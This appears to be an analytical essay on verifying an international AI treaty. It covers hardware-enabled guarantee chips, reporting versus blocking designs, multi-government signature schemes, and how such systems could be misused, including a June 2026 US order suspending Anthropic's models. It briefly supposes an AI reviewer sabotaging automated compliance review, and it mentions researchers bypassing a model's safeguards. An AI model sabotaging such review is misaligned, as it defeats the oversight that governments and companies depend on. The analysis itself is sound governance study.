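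Scher is more optimistic about how many people would obey a ban. Scher informally guesses that it would reduce the effort going into leading AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, algorithms would improve by only about 1–12% a year, and the example run would take more than 50 years to shrink to 16 chips. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and AI systems could do much of the work that people had stopped doing. A secret project would then need chips more than researchers. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project also says that substantial uncertainty remains about how to model secret projects and that members of its team had different intuitions about them.

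Governments could also try to prevent AI chips from spreading to small owners. Peter Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, but small organisations would lose some of the independence of owning their machines.

If monitoring has to expand, automated review could limit what officials see. Scher proposes that software examine a company's code and show inspectors only possible violations. The same approach could screen prompts. Both sides would need evidence that the review happened every time and that nobody could trick the software. If an AI system did the reviewing, they would also have to make sure it was not sabotaging the process.

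Bostrom's freedom tag also relied on automated review, which works less well as a safeguard as more people are reviewed. If users sent a billion prompts a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, officials would have 100,000 innocent prompts to read each day. Automated review is therefore a much better safeguard for code at a few dozen AI companies than for the conversations of everyone who uses AI.

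## Who could misuse the verification system?

Automated review can keep officials from reading most of what people write to an AI model, but it does not limit what else governments do with the verification equipment. A device that keeps a company's models and conversations completely secret could still shut down the company's data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could centralise power as well as information, and they advise particular caution with tools that can also enforce rules.

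### Reporting and blocking

Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025) describes what the device would have to do, using three standard terms from computer security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from computing. The owner of a flexHEG should be able to rely on confidentiality and integrity. The governing authority should control availability, and must be able to block a computation even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. This is compatible with privacy because a device can receive an order to stop without sending anything out.

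Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe several arrangements, some of which give governments much less power:

| What the device does | What happens if the owner breaks a rule | Main way to misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Other governments see a failed or missing report and decide how to respond | Demanding reports on matters outside the agreement |
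| Enforces shared rules | The chip refuses to do the work | Changing the rules to suit one government |
| Requires an operating licence | The authority can withhold the licence, and the chip stops | Shutting down an owner who has broken no rule |

A software update could turn a reporting device into a blocking one without any new hardware. In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the guarantee processor sits in the network card that connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. New software could make the card block data once the count of operations exceeds the agreed cap. A later version could block data whenever the owner lacked a valid licence, regardless of the count.

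Some equipment, such as passive optical splitters and clamp-on current probes, could not change in this way because it can only observe. Governments that wanted verification without a kill switch could choose such instruments, though they would learn less from a probe than from a device that inspects the chip's computations.

Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting devices would add little to governments' power, because owners would always know what they were reporting and could refuse an illegal demand, and because governments can already carry out surveillance fairly easily with ordinary technology. But a government could make the demand legal by making reporting a condition of running a data centre, and an owner who refused would then lose the business. Enforcement could also follow soon after reporting. Representative Foster already wants to follow the US bill on chip location with one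 on operating licences.

### Limits on the device and its makers

Dalrymple sets several conditions that would let owners trust the device:

- It can never help anyone watch the owner secretly, whatever software it receives later.
- Its core functions work even if data can enter the building but not leave. A chip could check its own location from signed satellite signals, for example, without reporting it to anyone.
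- It restricts computing only under published policies, so no authority has a secret lever for shutting down a data centre.
- The authority can permanently give up the power to make certain kinds of rule.

Nobody has built a device that meets these requirements, and Dalrymple says some of the engineering problems remain unsolved. Dalrymple also wants the authority to be able to update its policies about every ten minutes, so that it can respond to an AI emergency. A new policy could therefore shut a company down before it had time to object, even though the company could read the policy.

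Publishing the device's design would help outsiders look for hidden functions. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a very suspicious government, because a designer can hide a weakness even in a published design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency did this in two encryption standards. Rival governments could instead design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could supply its own processor for a device that locks unless both processors give the same output. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its own processor to approve forbidden work, but either could still shut the machine down by making its processor disagree. Adding a third processor and accepting any output that two of the three agree on would avoid that.

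A fixed limit on what the device can send would protect secrets even if its software were malicious. If it could send only one yes or no a day, with the rest of the message fixed in advance, it would release 365 bits a year, or about 45 letters of text, which is far too little to leak a model or a conversation. But a single bit could reveal whether anyone in the building has used a particular model, so governments would also have to agree on which questions the device may answer.

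### Who approves a change

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every major government or bloc must sign a new set of rules before the devices will accept it. Each set expires after perhaps three months, and a device with expired rules locks, so nobody can keep using old rules. If the governments cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

Choosing how many signatures an extension should require is difficult. If one were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If three governments shared control and an extension required two signatures, any two could threaten to let the third's chips lock.

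A vote would make new rules easier to pass but would protect outvoted countries less. If a new rule needed seven votes out of ten, a country with three votes could not stop the others from slowing down a chip or model used mainly by its own companies. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

Shutdowns need the same care as new rules. If a chip can run on a licence from any one of several governments, they can disable it only if they all agree. Plan A would instead let either government halt the chips alone, which would make it easier to respond to cheating but also make the shutdown power easier to abuse.

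All of this depends on signatures that nobody can forge. Someone who could calculate the governments' private keys could approve a rule for all of them, and requiring more signatures would not help if every government used the same weak method. Dalrymple recommended building post-quantum cryptography into the device from the start.

### A floor for small users

Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement features only in specialised AI chips. They also suggest a baseline that no later rule could remove. A device would allow any computation if it could confirm that it was part of a small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights, but say it would be very hard to build into early versions.

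Some readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, doubted that such a floor would last. The reader who feared restrictions on a home-built computer would accept rules only for hardware too powerful to run at home, and only if the limit rose as technology improved. This reader considered any restriction on what a normal household socket could power too dystopian. A household socket can power about one H100, so the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty would pass this test today. But governments would face pressure to lower the limit as algorithms improved, while the reader wants it to rise.

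Several people replied that AI chips are different enough from gaming chips for the law to distinguish between them. Another reader expected manufacturers to design chips that fell just outside the definition. Those chips would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would respond with a much broader definition. Something similar has happened with export controls. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that Nvidia developed its H20 chip specifically to comply with US limits on sales to China, and that the Trump administration blocked that chip too in April 2025. It allowed sales again in July.

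### A rule against one model

Suppose governments A, B and C control a set of blocking devices. New rules need all three signatures, and extensions need two. A company in country A releases a model that the government's critics use heavily. The government says the model is a security risk and asks for a rule that would stop any chip from running it.

Open designs and published rules would prevent government A from banning the model secretly, but would not invalidate the ban. The government could also disguise its purpose. Dalrymple would allow policies to include confidential data for security tests, since publishing the test questions could help attackers. A rule that every model must pass a secret test would look neutral, even if someone had chosen the questions so that the model the government wanted to ban would fail.

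Inspectors from B and C could confirm that the devices contained no hidden switch, but that would not help the company, because the devices would be enforcing the ban as written. A limit on outgoing data would not help either, since a chip can block a model from running without sending any data out.

The signatures are the main protection. Country B's government would probably refuse to sign if companies there relied on the model. But B and C may not care about a political dispute in another country, and they might have bans of their own that they want A to approve. Government A would also have some leverage, because B and C could extend the existing rules without A but would need its signature for a security fix. A could refuse to sign one until they accepted the ban.

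A permanent limit on future rules might prevent this if the three governments had agreed on one earlier. The limit could forbid rules that name a particular model, but government A could then ban a technical feature that only this model has. Aarne and Petrie think it would be hard to define a fair rule precisely enough for a device to check. They suggest a simpler limit, a ratchet that only lets rules become more permissive. It would block the ban, but also new safety rules, and owners could refuse updates that fixed security flaws.

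If the devices had a floor at 16 H100s, small groups such as universities could still run the model, since 16 of those chips have enough memory for even the largest open models. A company could not use it to serve millions of people.

If the devices could only report, government A could not use the chips to block the model. It would have to order the company to withdraw the model under national law, and B and C would have no say in that decision.

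### The June 2026 suspension

The US government gave such an order in June 2026, without any special device. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

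Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish its reasons. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Most users lost access to Fable for almost three weeks.

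The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken a different view of remote access to software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

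The order had none of the safeguards that researchers propose for devices. The government did not publish it, no other party had to approve it, and it applied to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the order's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dismiss.

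This supports the argument Plan A's defenders made to Séb Krier that the US government can already control AI companies if it wants to. However, the letter worked because Anthropic obeyed it and ran the models on computers it could control. A letter could not have recalled an open-weight model from thousands of other people's machines, but blocking devices on those machines could have stopped it from running. Such devices would therefore add most to a government's power over foreign owners and anyone else who would ignore an order. A government could also use them without going through a company that could tell the public, as Anthropic did the same day.

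The power to suspend a model can affect a company even when that power isn't being used. Fortune (2026) listed another shutdown among the possible obstacles to Anthropic's plans to go public. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to new models and provide staff to help test them, though it said this partly continued earlier work.

Congress may give such powers a clearer legal basis. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July proposal covering models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model down or shut it off, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

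### What a rival government would refuse

The critics of Plan A expected governments to drop a system's privacy protections and keep the rest. The best reply is that the United States and China could not do this freely, because each would refuse equipment that exposed its own secrets. China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 suggests such a refusal is realistic.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling H20 chips to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks". According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. This is weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and Nvidia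 denied that it did. China still acted on the suspicion, and by 12 August it had urged companies to avoid the chip, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Nvidia responded to the wider debate that August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws that others could exploit, and the government's access undermined users' trust. Nvidia had sales to protect, but the security argument is sound, and it applies partly to flexHEGs too. Publishing the rules and requiring several signatures would remove the secrecy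 and the single key holder, but a software flaw could still let someone take over many devices at once, as Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge.

In its post, Nvidia distinguished kill switches from optional software that customers control. Its Fleet Intelligence tool only reports on chips and does not disable them, but it will no longer be optional for overseas neoclouds.

Rival governments also have a selfish reason to prefer devices that only report. If one side secretly found a way to disable the blocking function in its own chips, the other side's chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie illustrate this with a simple model in which each side values winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the current balance, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to either side. Breaking the agreement first is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 ×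 the chance of winning, which exceeds the value of keeping the agreement (1) only if the chance of winning is above 74%. With reporting devices, the other side could respond as soon as it detected the violation, which would keep the chance closer to 50%. The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If winning were worth twice as much as the current balance, a 56% chance would be enough.

So the reply is fairly convincing for secrets that one government wants to keep from another, but much less convincing for citizens' privacy. China would refuse a device that let Americans read Chinese military data, but it has little reason to object if the US government reads Americans' conversations with chatbots. Likewise, the United States has little strategic reason to reject an agreement over China's monitoring of its own citizens. Each government could accept strict limits on the shared equipment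 and then collect whatever data it wanted at home through separate equipment or a legal order.

If both countries used identical devices, their citizens would gain some indirect protection, because a hidden channel for American surveillance would also be in China's data centres, and Chinese engineers would have good reason to look for it. Their search would not cover records that American companies already hold. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The June order also gave companies a reason to collect more data, because a company that knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans.

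Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. Citizens would need those protections more than they would need a foreign veto. In the voting scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to demand its own vote, but people who use chatbots would have to rely on their own courts and legislatures.
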